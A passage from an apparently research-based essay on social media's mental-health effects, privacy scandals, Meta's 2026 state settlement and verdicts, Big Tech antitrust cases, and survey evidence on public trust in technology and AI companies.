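Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin came closer to measuring the effect on a whole community in *Social Media and Mental Health* (2022). Facebook opened to American colleges a few at a time from 2004, so they could compare health surveys from colleges that already had it with those from colleges that did not. Students' mental health worsened by about 0.085 standard deviations after Facebook arrived, which they put at roughly a fifth of the effect of losing a job. They thought the most likely reason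 was that students compared themselves unfavorably with their friends. Facebook had only just begun to sell advertising then, and for most of the period it had no ranked feed or phone app. Social networks therefore caused at least some of the harm independently of the advertising model.

### The dispute about teenagers

In the main US government survey, the share of teenagers reporting a major depressive episode in the past year rose from 8% in 2010 to about 20% in 2021. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt argues in *The Anxious Generation* (2024) that smartphones and social media caused much of the increase, especially among girls. The rise began in the early 2010s, when teenagers were getting smartphones, but many other things also changed in those years.

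In *The Association Between Adolescent Well-Being and Digital Technology Use* (2019), Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski analyzed surveys of 355,358 teenagers in thousands of ways, so that no single choice of method would decide the result. Technology use accounted for at most 0.4% of the differences in well-being, and regularly eating potatoes had nearly as negative an association with well-being. Haidt and the psychologist Jean Twenge replied that this average combined boys with girls, and social media with television and computers. They put the correlation at roughly 0.15 to 0.2 for girls' social media use alone.

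Squaring the correlation makes these figures comparable, because it gives the share of the differences that one variable can account for. A correlation of 0.2 accounts for 4%, which is ten times Orben and Przybylski's figure. That leaves 96% to other causes, though a weak correlation across all teenagers could hide a large effect on a few of them. In 2023 the US Surgeon General cited a study in which teenagers who spent more than three hours a day on social media had about twice the risk of symptoms of depression and anxiety.

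None of these correlations shows whether social media use or mental health problems came first. The psychologist Candice Odgers, reviewing Haidt's book in the journal *Nature*, argued that young people who already have mental health problems tend to use social media more. A committee of the National Academies of Sciences reviewed the research in 2023 and concluded that it did not show that social media had changed adolescents' health across the population.

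Experiments have not settled whether social media harms mental health. The psychologist Christopher Ferguson combined 27 of them in 2024 and found an average effect of about 0.09 standard deviations, which he could not distinguish from zero. Jonathan Haidt and Zach Rausch replied that many of the experiments lasted a week or less, when people who quit may have symptoms like withdrawal, and that the longer ones showed benefits. Most of the participants were adults, so the experiments provide little evidence about 13-year-olds.

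Haidt is probably right that social media could seriously harm some girls even if its average effect is small. The evidence is much weaker for his larger claim that social media explains most of the rise in depression. But parents and juries acted without waiting for researchers to agree.

### How the harms became public

In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency (NSA), gave journalists secret documents about the agency's surveillance. One program obtained emails, chats and files from nine companies, including Microsoft, Google, Facebook and Apple. The companies denied giving the agency direct access to their servers. Other documents showed that the NSA had copied data from the private cables that linked Google's and Yahoo's data centers abroad. Both companies then encrypted that traffic. Snowden was exposing government surveillance, but the agency could collect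 so much because the companies already held the data.

In a Pew survey a few months later, 91% of adults agreed that consumers had lost control over how companies collect and use their personal information. In a follow-up survey about a year after that, only 30% had done anything to hide their information from the government.

The next scandal began in 2014, when Aleksandr Kogan, a researcher at Cambridge University, offered Facebook users a personality quiz. About 270,000 people installed it, and Facebook's rules at the time let an app collect information about its users' friends as well. The quiz therefore captured data from about 87 million profiles, which Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm, bought and used to target ads in the 2016 election, according to ABC News' *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion* (2026). Facebook learned of this in 2015 and told the firm to delete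 the data, but it did not tell the users. They found out that a friend's quiz could give away their data in March 2018, when a former employee of the firm went to the press. Britain's data protection regulator later concluded that the firm's methods were mostly standard, so its influence on the election was probably small.

Many Facebook users reacted without leaving. In a Pew survey in spring 2018, 54% of users had changed their privacy settings in the past year, and 26% had deleted the app from their phones. Yet the number of daily users in the United States and Canada stayed at about 185 million, and the company's revenue rose 37% in 2018. In 2019 the FTC fined the company $5 billion.

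In September 2021 The Wall Street Journal began publishing internal documents from Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, who testified to the Senate the next month. In one document, 32% of teenage girls said that when they felt bad about their bodies, Instagram made them feel worse. Facebook replied that the research covered 12 problems, and that body image was the only one where girls who struggled with it were more likely to say Instagram made it worse than better. The surveys recorded what teenagers believed and did not measure the effect of using Instagram. The documents mattered in the later lawsuits as evidence of what the company knew.

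### Meta's settlement with the states

Attorneys general from both parties began investigating soon after the Journal's reports, and 29 states sued Meta together in 2023. They accused it of designing features that hooked children, hiding the risks, and collecting data from children under 13 without the parental consent that the 1998 children's privacy law requires.

At the trial, which opened in California in August 2026, former Meta engineering director Arturo Béjar testified that the company focused on how often and how long people used its products. If users stepped away, he said, "they are not going to make any money" (Ortutay and Chan, 2026, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*). Meta settled on August 26, about a week after the trial began, and the judge approved the deal the same day (Law360, *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*).

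Meta's settlement with 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories is worth up to $17.1 billion, and Texas made a separate deal for more than $1 billion, according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026). The settlement is therefore smaller and less certain than the widely repeated figure of $18 billion from 48 states, which combines the two agreements and also appears in The McDowell News. Florida and New Mexico joined neither agreement.

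The larger agreement guarantees only $12.2 billion, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Ellison secures sweeping measures from Meta to protect children* (2026). The states get the rest only if Meta's rivals accept similar terms. Meta's *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026) says that YouTube and TikTok must adopt a one-hour daily limit and other measures, and make matching payments. Meta will pay over ten years, so the guaranteed sum is about $1.2 billion a year, or roughly two days' revenue at its 2025 rate of $201 billion.

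Under the agreement, users under 18 get a two-hour daily limit across Facebook and Instagram and a block from midnight to 6 a.m. Meta must mute most notifications during school hours, hide the number of likes, offer a feed that does not use personal data to choose posts, and look harder for children under 13. An independent auditor will check compliance. Minnesota's announcement describes the time limit as a "hard cap", but a parent can lift it, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026). Direct messages do not count toward the limit.

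These terms restrict the features that hold attention, but they leave the advertising model in place. In a 2023 Gallup survey, teenagers reported spending an average of 0.9 hours a day on Instagram, 1.5 on TikTok and 1.9 on YouTube. A two-hour limit would therefore affect only Meta's heavier teenage users, though they may be the ones at most risk. Teenagers who reach the limit can also switch to Meta's rivals, which Platformer points out use much the same mix of video, recommendations and notifications. An expert interviewed for Harvard Gazette's *Will Meta settlement reduce physical, mental health risks for young users?* (2026) expects determined teenagers to find ways around the rules.

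Daphne Keller, a specialist in internet law, has a different objection. In *A Close Read of Big TikTok and Meta Settlements Raises Important Questions*, Keller (2026) argues that private settlements let state officials get around the First Amendment without public debate. Congress has not acted on children's safety, and courts would strike down many of the laws states have proposed because they conflict with that amendment. She is also troubled that states earn more if they persuade Meta's competitors to sign. A month after Meta's deal, TikTok agreed to pay Alabama $116.2 million, and another $183.8 million if enough other states settled.

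Because Meta admitted no wrongdoing, the settlement is not evidence that its products harmed anyone. In New Mexico, however, a jury imposed a $375 million penalty over children's safety in March 2026, and a judge later ordered Meta to pay another $567 million after ruling that its platforms had contributed to a "public nuisance", according to Gizmodo's *Meta Officially Ruled a ‘Public Nuisance’*.

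In September a second New Mexico jury, in a case that grew out of the Cambridge Analytica scandal, found that 26 of 29 statements by Meta and its leaders about matters such as privacy and hate speech had been misleading. The jury counted more than 43 million violations, each punishable by a fine of up to $5,000. In October the judge set the penalty at $25 billion, five times the FTC's fine, though The Straits Times reports that he thought state law could justify $219 billion. Meta says it will appeal and that New Mexico did not prove that anyone was misled.

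The largest of these penalties, the settlement and the $25 billion order, came too late to explain the first jump in opposition to data centers, which Annenberg's pollsters finished measuring in July. The March verdict could have contributed.

### Why people stayed

People's opinions of the internet remained mostly positive despite these practices. In YouGov's *Technology and Its Effects* (2026), a survey of 2,177 US adult citizens in February and March, 72% said the internet had been good for their own lives and 8% said it had been bad. Two-thirds thought it had been good for society.

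YouGov also asked how technology affects particular parts of people's lives. For attention span, 21% thought the effect was good and 38% thought it was bad. Opinion was evenly split on mental health (27% good, 26% bad) and most negative on sleep (14% good, 40% bad). "Technology" here includes phones and television as well as the internet. Each question went to a random half of the sample, so the margin of error is about 4 points, but the gaps for attention span and sleep are too large to be due to chance.

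The survey's respondents viewed social media less favorably than the internet. Only 26% said social media had been good for society, and 53% said it had been bad. The figures for AI were 29% and 44%, much closer to those for social media than to those for the internet. Respondents were almost evenly divided on whether to trust technology companies to use technology responsibly (47% did and 46% did not), while 67% trusted banks. Since 72% valued the internet and 83% were concerned about technology's effect on personal privacy, more than half must have held both views.

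The simplest explanation for why people kept using the platforms is that the services are very useful. Erik Brynjolfsson, Avinash Collis and Felix Eggers (2019) asked Americans to choose between keeping a type of online service and being paid to go without it for a year. The median person would have needed $17,530 to give up search engines. The choices about search were hypothetical, and people can avoid Google without giving up search altogether. Still, a large benefit can easily outweigh a real worry about privacy.

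Researchers call the gap between what people say about privacy and what they do the privacy paradox. One explanation is that people care less about privacy than they claim. If so, those who say they care most should give away their data about as readily as everyone else, and for very little. Susan Athey, Christian Catalini and Catherine Tucker tested this with 3,108 undergraduates at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They asked the students for their friends' email addresses and offered some of them a free pizza. Students offered pizza were more likely to give real addresses, including those who had said they valued privacy.

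How much people will pay for privacy depends heavily on whether they already have it. Alessandro Acquisti, Leslie John and George Loewenstein gave shoppers at a mall either an untraceable $10 gift card or a $12 card linked to their name, then let them swap. About half of those who started with the untraceable card kept it, but only about one in ten of those who started with the traceable card gave up $2 for privacy. Online, people are nearly always tracked by default, so their behavior may reflect that default more than their preferences. The legal scholar Daniel Solove adds that sharing an address in one situation does not show that someone places little value on privacy in general.

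Nora Draper and Joseph Turow offer another explanation, which they call digital resignation. They argue that people want control over their data but have stopped trying to get it because they have concluded that they cannot. In 2015 Turow, Michael Hennessy and Draper surveyed 1,506 American internet users for *The Tradeoff Fallacy*. They classed 58% as resigned, meaning that they wanted control over what marketers could learn about them but had come to accept that they had little. People who knew more about marketing practices were more likely to be resigned, which is evidence against the idea that people handed over data because they did not understand what companies did with it.

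If people are resigned to tracking, they should also refuse it once refusing is easy and seems to work. For years American advertisers ran a program that let people opt out of targeted ads through an icon that few noticed. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Shaoyin Du found that only 0.23% of ads went to people who had opted out this way. When Apple began showing iPhone users a prompt with a button to refuse tracking in 2021, most American users refused, by most early estimates. People's wish for privacy cannot have changed that much in a few years, so the effort of refusing must explain much of the difference. But Apple's users gave up nothing they could see by refusing, so their choice does not show that they would give something up for privacy.

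Habit also keeps some people online. Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song ran an experiment with about 2,000 Android users, and those who could set optional limits on their own phone use through an app cut it by about 16%. They estimated that lapses of self-control account for 31% of the time people spend on social media.

Network effects can make someone better off staying on a platform even if they want to leave. A social network becomes more useful to each person as more people they know join it, and anyone who quits alone loses touch with everyone who stays. If this is why people stay, they should demand money to quit alone but accept much less, or even pay, to have everyone quit together.

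Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues tested the prediction with more than 1,000 college students in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2023). On average, students wanted to be paid $59 to leave TikTok for four weeks, or $47 to leave Instagram, if other students stayed. They would have paid $28 to have everyone, including themselves, leave TikTok, and $10 to have everyone leave Instagram. Students may be unusually sensitive to missing out, and adults who use Facebook to sell furniture probably feel differently. But the result shows how a service can keep users who would prefer it did not exist.

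## How did a few companies come to dominate, and did the public object?

Network effects keep students on TikTok even though many of them would pay to be rid of it. They also protect old platforms from new ones. A new social network can be better in every other way and still fail because people's friends aren't on it. Marketplaces work similarly. Shoppers go to Amazon because most sellers are there, and sellers go there to reach the shoppers. Economists call it market concentration when a few firms hold most of a market.

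People don't need their friends to use the same search engine, yet by 2020 Google handled about 90% of American searches. The evidence on how it kept that share is unusually good, because a federal trial in 2023 made public many of its contracts and internal estimates.

### Why Apple kept choosing Google

Google first won users with a better product. Vaheesan (2026), in *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper*, credits it with beating AltaVista, HotBot and Lycos through a cleaner page and better results. This concession is notable because Vaheesan works for the Open Markets Institute, an advocacy group that backed the government against Google in court.

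As the number of searches grew, each one cost Google less, because a search company has to copy and index billions of web pages whether a million people use its engine or a billion. In 2020 Google estimated that Apple would have to spend about $20 billion to match Google's search equipment. More searches also made the results better. When people skip the top result and click one lower down, the software learns to rank the lower one higher. This matters most for rare searches, which a small engine may see only a few times a year. The trial judge, Amit Mehta, found that Google received nine times as many searches a day as all its rivals combined, and 19 times as many on mobile devices.

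Google also paid companies, including Samsung and Verizon, to make it the default search engine, the one a device uses unless its owner changes the setting. Apple received the most, an estimated $20 billion in 2022. An economist testifying for Google accidentally revealed in court that Apple received 36% of the advertising revenue from searches in its Safari browser. If both figures are right, those searches earned Google about $55 billion, roughly a third of its search revenue that year.

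A made-up example shows why rivals could not outbid Google. Suppose iPhone searches earn Google $100 in advertising, and it pays Apple $36 of that to be the default search engine. A smaller rival has fewer advertisers competing for each search, so the same searches might earn it only $60. If the rival became the default and half the users switched back to Google, it would earn $30, so it could not match Google's offer even by giving Apple all of it. The rival needs more searches to attract advertisers, but it cannot afford the default position that would bring them.

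Google argued that Apple picked it because it was the best search engine. Eddy Cue, a senior Apple executive, testified that no price Microsoft could offer would persuade Apple to switch to Bing. But Google's own staff did not expect users to choose a search engine on quality alone. In 2020, they estimated that Google would lose 60% to 80% of its searches on Apple's mobile devices if it were no longer the default in Safari.

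Hunt Allcott and colleagues tested these explanations in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (2025), an experiment with American desktop users. Making Google users choose a search engine raised Bing's share by only about 1 percentage point. When the researchers changed people's default to Bing, many never switched back. A third of the people they paid to use Bing for two weeks wanted to keep using it. Most people choose Google when asked, but they seem to know little about Bing, and the default deals gave them few occasions to learn about it.

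### Buying companies that might have become rivals

Google made more than 260 acquisitions between 2001 and 2020, or about one every four weeks, according to a House Judiciary Committee count that Vaheesan cites. Most were small, but Android gave Google a phone operating system on which to promote its search engine, and DoubleClick gave it the software that publishers use to sell advertising space.

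Facebook bought the photo-sharing app Instagram for $1 billion in 2012 and the messaging service WhatsApp for about $19 billion in 2014. Zuckerberg had written in a 2008 email that "it is better to buy than compete". Federal officials reviewed both deals and let them go ahead. Instagram had 13 employees when Facebook bought it, and nobody can say whether it would have grown into a serious rival or faded away without Facebook's money and engineers.

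### Where the American cases stand

American law lets a company become a monopoly by offering a better product, but forbids it from protecting the monopoly by shutting out rivals. The government has to prove that a company dominates a market and used improper means, and then persuade a judge to order an effective remedy, which has been the hardest step so far.

The Justice Department and 11 states sued Google over its search business in October 2020, and Judge Amit Mehta ruled in August 2024 that the company had illegally maintained its monopoly. In September 2025 he banned exclusive deals and ordered Google to share some search data with rivals, but he let it keep Chrome and continue paying to be the default search engine. He thought a ban on payments would hurt Apple and the other recipients, and that AI companies were already putting pressure on Google.

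The government and Google both appealed. The government wants the court to end the revenue sharing, according to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026). Google wants the whole verdict overturned. Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal* reports that both asked for a hearing as early as December 9, 2026.

**Google advertising technology.** Google owns both a leading exchange that auctions advertising space on websites and the software that many publishers use to offer that space. In April 2025 Judge Leonie Brinkema ruled that Google had illegally monopolized both markets, partly by requiring publishers to use the software to get access to the exchange. In September 2026 she refused to make Google sell the exchange, calling a sale "neither realistic nor needed", according to TechSpot's *A judge ruled Google broke antitrust law*.

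Google must instead connect its exchange and its software to rivals' tools, and share more data. The Department of Justice (2026) welcomed the decision as a significant victory but was still considering its options. A month later the two sides submitted a draft judgment in which they disagreed about the deadline for opening the exchange to rivals. The government wanted six months and Google wanted 12 (Rijo, 2026).

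**Meta.** The FTC sued Meta in December 2020 to make it give up Instagram and WhatsApp. Judge James Boasberg ruled for Meta in November 2025, finding that it now competes with TikTok and YouTube and so had no monopoly. The FTC has asked an appeals court to reinstate the case. Meta's lawyers replied that friends' posts make up less than 15% of what people see in Facebook's feed and 5% in Instagram's, according to MediaPost's *Meta Fights FTC Bid To Revive Monopoly Charges* (2026). If so, friends keep fewer people on Facebook than they once did. But students demanded money to quit TikTok by themselves, even though most of its videos come from strangers, so network effects do not depend only on friends' posts.

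The FTC and 17 states sued Amazon in September 2023, alleging that it punishes sellers who offer lower prices elsewhere, for instance by making their products harder to find, and pushes them to pay for its delivery service. Amazon says that its practices keep prices low. No court has decided who is right. *Price Fixing* (Rhodes, 2026) gives March 29, 2027 as the trial date in Seattle, though the two sides argued in October about whether to delay it. The FTC and 22 states filed another suit on August 31, 2026, alleging that Amazon had manipulated the prices of ads on its site and overcharged advertisers by more than $20 billion, according to Law360's *FTC, AGs Say Amazon Pocketed $20B With Fraudulent Auctions*.

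According to Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'*, the government has failed in all three of its attempts to break up a large technology company, with trials against Amazon and Apple still to come. Vaheesan objects that two judges found Google had broken the law and then left it able to do so again. Google argued in the advertising case that its exchange handles 55 million requests a second and that a breakup would endanger websites that depend on it. The judges' caution about breaking working systems is reasonable, but it also rewards a company for making itself hard to replace. Investors do not seem worried, as the share price of Alphabet, Google's parent company, rose 45% in the year after Mehta's remedies, according to ABC News' *Judge orders changes to Google's digital ads business* (2026), though enthusiasm about AI probably explains much of the rise.

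The European Union relies more on rules that apply before anyone has won a lawsuit. Since March 2024, its Digital Markets Act has required the largest platforms ("gatekeepers") to offer users a choice of browser and search engine and to get consent before combining personal data across services. The European Commission can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue, but its first fines, in April 2025, were much smaller, at €500 million for Apple and €200 million for Meta. Rules like these are faster than trials, but they do not guarantee competition. As Allcott's experiment would lead one to expect, Google still handles about nine in ten searches in Europe, years after it began showing Android users a choice of search engines.

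### What Americans told pollsters about power

Americans clearly think technology companies are too powerful. It is less clear how strongly they feel, and some of the most quoted figures come from groups with a stake in the results.

Axios' *Americans say large tech companies have too much power* reports a YouGov poll of 1,275 adults from July 2026, in which 71% said the companies had too much power and 2% said they had too little. When asked about using existing antitrust laws against them, 68% were in favor, 3% were opposed, and 29% took neither side or did not know, so many people probably have no firm opinion about enforcement. The Little Tech Association, a lobby group for smaller technology companies, paid for the poll. One of the association's largest funders is Yelp, which is suing Google over search.

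In December 2025, Morning Consult polled 1,800 registered voters for the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns for tighter rules on large technology companies. Asked "Do you think tech companies have too much influence in Washington?", 61% chose yes over no or not sure. Earlier parts of the interview may have steered them. Tech Oversight's *National Tracking Poll* (2025), which prints every question in order, shows that respondents had first reacted to seven statements about AI, five of them about harms such as lost jobs. They had then read about a White House dinner for technology executives and an executive order restricting state AI laws.

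An earlier, more balanced question in the same poll asked whether events like the dinner give companies undue influence or let officials hear industry's concerns. Respondents chose undue influence by 42% to 35%. The two questions also differ in subject, so wording doesn't explain all of the 19-point gap between 42% and 61%, but 61% is probably somewhat high.

In a June 2026 Fox News poll of 1,002 registered voters, 52% called Big Tech the greater threat to the country's future and 47% chose big government (*Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat*). A Democratic and a Republican firm conducted the poll together. In 2019, 35% chose Big Tech and 58% chose big government. Big Tech's 5-point lead in 2026 is within the margin of error for the gap between two answers, which is about 6 points in a poll this size, but the change since 2019 is much too large to be chance. Donald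 Trump was president both times, so a change of party in the White House cannot explain it.

Still, the question made people choose between two unpopular labels, so the result could also have moved toward Big Tech because voters worried less about government than before. Even after that shift, 79% of the same voters said they control technology rather than the reverse, about the same share as nearly 30 years earlier.

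Pew Research Center, which has no stake in antitrust enforcement, found similar results in early 2024. In its survey, 78% of adults said that social media companies had too much power and influence in politics, but only 51% wanted the government to regulate major technology companies more than it did. So the public's concern was not limited to the advocacy groups' polls, but people who were concerned did not always support more regulation. Congress has felt little pressure to act. In 2022, a bipartisan bill to stop the largest platforms from favoring their own products passed the Senate Judiciary Committee by 16 votes to 6, but the full Senate never voted on it.

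People also rate several of these companies highly when asked about them by name. In a survey that the technology news site The Verge published in 2020, about nine in ten respondents had a favorable opinion of Google and Amazon, and nearly as many had one of Microsoft. For Facebook, the figure was 71%. Yet 56% of respondents thought the government should break up technology companies that control too much of the economy. The favorable ratings predate the AI boom and may have fallen since.

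People can hold both opinions, just as they can like a company without trusting it. Dominance may also partly explain the high ratings, since people who have hardly used Bing have little to compare Google with. Some commentators cite the ratings to argue against the idea that people oppose data centers mainly because they distrust AI and the companies behind it.

### The same companies build the data centers

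Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta are the largest builders of AI data centers. Three of them are defendants in the current monopoly cases, and Microsoft lost an earlier one. In 2000 a judge ordered Microsoft split in two for protecting its Windows monopoly. An appeals court overturned the breakup the next year but upheld the main finding against the company.

Four of the largest US technology companies have budgeted $725 billion for capital spending in 2026, or about $2 billion a day, up from roughly $400 billion in 2025. At the start of 2026, Amazon planned to spend about $200 billion and Alphabet at least $175 billion. Few other companies could spend that much. These four can because search, advertising, online retail, software and cloud computing are so profitable.

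Newer AI companies also depend on the large technology companies. Microsoft owns about a quarter of OpenAI, while Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic and rent it computing power. Judge Mehta saw a risk that Google would repeat its search strategy with AI, and his ban on exclusive deals also covers Gemini, Google's AI assistant. But a few companies may not come to dominate AI in the same way, because switching chatbots is easier than leaving a social network, and OpenAI built the most popular chatbot without owning a phone or a search engine.

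When Amazon itself asks to build a data center nearby, residents can draw on their existing opinions of Amazon. That is harder when the applicant is a specialist developer that plans to lease the building to a technology company, as many do, because residents may never have heard of the developer.

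## How far has trust fallen, and have AI companies inherited the distrust?

Ten years ago, many Americans would probably have been pleased to hear that Google or Amazon wanted to build nearby. In 2015, 71% of Americans said technology companies had a positive effect on the country. By 2019 only 50% did, and the share who called the effect negative had risen from 17% to 33%, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans have become much less positive about tech companies’ impact*.

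Most of that loss was specific to technology companies. Later in this period, Republicans' views of banks and large corporations improved while Democrats' worsened, so the overall ratings changed little. Churches lost 7 points between 2017 and 2019, mainly among Democrats. Ratings of technology companies fell by about the same amount in both parties.

Two surveys four years apart can't show which events caused the fall, but the most obvious explanation is the platforms' own conduct. In that period, Russian agents posed as Americans on Facebook during the 2016 election, and the Cambridge Analytica scandal broke. Technology companies' reputation went from unusually good to fairly ordinary, though it was still better than that of banks, which 39% rated positively.

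### Confidence since 2020

Gallup added large technology companies to its standard confidence question in 2020. The share with "a great deal" or "quite a lot" of confidence in them fell from 32% that year to 20% in June 2026, the lowest so far, according to Gallup's *Confidence in U.S. Institutions Remains Near All-Time Low*. Gallup's question differs from Pew's, so the two sets of figures do not form one series.

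Gallup also averages its results for 14 institutions that it has rated every year since 1993, including Congress, the police, banks and newspapers. The table compares the two trends, using averages calculated from the yearly figures in Gallup's *June Wave 1* (2026). The last column gives the share of adults who feel more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, from *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026).

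| Year | Confidence in large technology companies | Average confidence in 14 institutions | More concerned than excited about AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 32% | 36% | not asked |
| 2021 | 29% | 33% | 37% |
| 2022 | 26% | 27% | 38% |
| 2023 | 26% | 26% | 52% |
| 2024 | 27% | 28% | 51% |
| 2025 | 24% | 28% | 50% |
| 2026 | 20% | 27% | 52% |

Between 2020 and 2026, confidence in technology companies fell 12 points, while confidence in the average institution fell 9, so most of the drop seems to reflect a general decline. Confidence in the medical system, the public schools and the Supreme Court fell more than confidence in technology companies. But 2020 is an awkward starting point, because confidence in medicine and schools had jumped at the start of the pandemic.

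The timing suggests a larger loss specific to technology. Until 2022, confidence in technology companies fell less than the average. It held steady for the next two years, then dropped 7 points from 2024 to 2026, while the average dropped about 1. Only confidence in the medical system fell more in that period.

Gallup interviews about 1,000 people each time, so the drop from 27% to 20% is barely too large to be explained by chance. The share with very little or no confidence in large technology companies rose from 32% in 2025 to 41% in 2026, which is stronger evidence of a change. No other institution on the list had a similar increase.

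Technology companies have also lost most of their advantage over other large firms. Gallup rates them separately from "big business", and their lead shrank from 13 points in 2020 to 3 points in 2026.

The remaining confidence varies by party and age. Among Republicans, 29% have a great deal or quite a lot of confidence in large technology companies, compared with 13% of Democrats. In Pew's 2019 survey, Democrats were the more positive party, by 54% to 44%. Among adults under 35, 56% have very little confidence in these companies, about twice the share among people over 55 (27%). The age gap is almost as large for big business in general (62% against 37%), so growing up with social media may not fully explain young adults' harsher view of technology companies.

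### The computer industry is still popular

Gallup also asks people to rate business sectors on a five-point scale from very positive to very negative. In August 2025, 59% viewed the computer industry positively, compared with an average of 38% for all 25 sectors, according to Gallup's *Farming, Computer, Restaurant Industries Lead U.S. Ratings*. Only farming scored higher, by one point.

The computer industry was historically the most popular sector, but its rating was down to 51% in 2021, and Gallup recorded a new low in 2022. The rating had recovered to 52% by 2024, according to Gallup's *Work and Education* (2024), while confidence in large technology companies fell.

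The name of the sector probably explains much of the difference. "The computer industry" brings to mind laptops and the people who make them, while "large technology companies" draws attention to size. Gallup lists the internet industry as a separate sector, and in 2025 no more than 43% rated it positively, compared with 59% for the computer industry. The computer industry's rating is therefore weak evidence that Americans trust AI companies.

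### Trust in AI companies

Trust in AI companies varies widely across surveys, depending on what people are asked to trust the companies with. One of the lowest figures comes from a YouGov survey sponsored by the AI company Anthropic (2026), which covered 51,993 people aged 16 and over in November and December 2025. Only 15% trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, compared with 20% for the federal government, 19% for state and local government, and 43% for independent experts.

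Anthropic has little reason to exaggerate distrust of its own industry, although low trust does support its argument for mandatory safety testing. The sample is very large, but it came from YouGov's online panel, so the margin of error of 0.6 points understates the uncertainty. The wording also makes a low figure more likely, because someone can think a company competent to run a chatbot and still not want it to decide how the whole technology develops. AI companies came last, but only 5 points behind the federal government, so their low figure of 15% probably largely reflects reluctance to leave such decisions to anyone powerful.

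Pew asked 5,119 adults a milder question in February 2026. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 59% had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly, the same share as in 2024. Even more (67%) lacked confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively. Confidence in the companies did not improve even though the share of adults who use chatbots rose from 33% to 49% over the same two years, though Pew changed the chatbot question slightly.

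Bentley University and Gallup ask each year how much people trust businesses to use AI responsibly. In 2026, 27% answered "a lot" or "some", down from 31% in 2025 but a little above the results for 2023 and 2024, according to Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026). The question covers every business that uses AI, such as an insurer sorting claims, so it is a poor measure of trust in OpenAI or Google.

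Edelman, a public relations firm that surveys trust in many countries, found that 35% of Americans trusted AI companies in 2024, down from 50% five years earlier. Its 2026 survey found that trust in technology companies had fallen 3 points worldwide in a year (Jones, 2026, *Trust in tech companies dropped globally*). Edelman sells advice on reputation, so it benefits when executives worry about trust, but it has asked similar questions for years, and the trend should be more reliable than any single figure.

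Other surveys cover AI itself. A team led by Rutgers University surveyed 5,154 adults online in July 2026, using quotas to match the population rather than random sampling. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that 46% were confident AI would act in the public interest, almost the same as in late 2024. The share who said they were angry about AI rose from 19% to 30%.

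In a June 2026 survey of 3,488 adults, 52% were more concerned than excited about AI, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% were equally both (Pew Research Center, 2026). The margin of error is 1.8 points, so the small changes since 2023 mean little. Someone can also be concerned about what criminals or governments might do with AI and have no complaint about AI companies.

AI companies clearly start from a low level of trust, but the evidence that it is still falling is weaker. Pew's figure did not change in two years, and the Bentley-Gallup figure fell by only 4 points. Confidence in large technology companies did fall, and the AI boom may be part of the reason, since the same companies were adding AI to their search engines, phones and office software during those years.

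### Did people carry their distrust over from the platforms?

Some of the best evidence that AI companies inherited the distrust comes from before chatbots were popular. Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe's *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends* (2019) reports a survey of 2,000 American adults from June 2018, three months after the Cambridge Analytica story broke. The survey asked how much confidence they had in various organizations to develop AI in the public's interest. About half had at least a fair amount of confidence in university researchers. Facebook did worst, with about four in ten people having no confidence in it at all.

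Hardly any of these people could have known much about Facebook's work on AI, so they must have judged it mostly by what they thought of the social network. But Microsoft, Google and Amazon scored well above Facebook in the same survey, so people did not distrust every company in the industry equally.

A more general test would compare the same people's opinions of social media and AI. A May 2023 Pew survey came close. It found that 77% of adults had little or no trust in the leaders of social media companies to admit mistakes and take responsibility for misusing data, while 70% of those who had heard of AI had little or no trust in companies to make responsible decisions about using it in their products.

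In November 2025, 58% of the 10,357 adults in Pew Research Center's *Political Typology Survey* (2026) said the increased use of AI in daily life was bad for society, and 59% said the same of more people getting their news from social media. Anywhere from 17% to 58% of adults could have given both answers, so these totals don't show whether people hold one attitude toward both technologies.

The YouGov survey of early 2026 has the same limitation. In that survey, opinions of AI's effect on society were closer to those of social media than to those of the internet. The pattern was similar for respondents' own lives, with 30% calling AI's effect positive and 26% negative, compared with 35% and 30% for social media. If people are using any earlier technology as a guide to AI, it is more likely to be social media than the internet as a whole.

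In one of two studies that compared individuals, the psychologists Astrid Schepman and Paul Rodway (2023) tested a questionnaire on attitudes toward AI and found that people who distrusted corporations more also viewed AI more negatively. Trust in other people was related mainly to seeing AI's benefits. A generally suspicious temperament therefore does not seem to fully explain the link between distrust of companies and dislike of AI.

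The other study, *Public Opinion and the Rise of Digital Minds* (2025), by Justin Bullock, Janet Pauketat and colleagues, analyzed answers from 1,099 American adults. The answers came from the 2023 Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey, run by the Sentience Institute, a research group. People who trusted AI companies more were less inclined to support restrictions such as slowing AI development or banning some advanced systems. People who trusted the government more were more inclined to support them, as were people who saw greater risks.

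In the AIMS survey, people who distrusted AI companies also tended to want limits on them. The researchers did not compare this distrust with earlier opinions of platforms, so we can't tell from the survey where it came from. The survey is also from 2023, when many respondents had never used a chatbot.

### Why a correlation would not settle it

Distrust of social media companies and distrust of AI companies can go together even if neither causes the other. Suppose, as a made-up example, that half the population is wary of every large institution. In this half, 80% distrust social media companies and 80% distrust AI companies. In the other half, 40% distrust each. Suppose also that within each half, the two opinions are unrelated.

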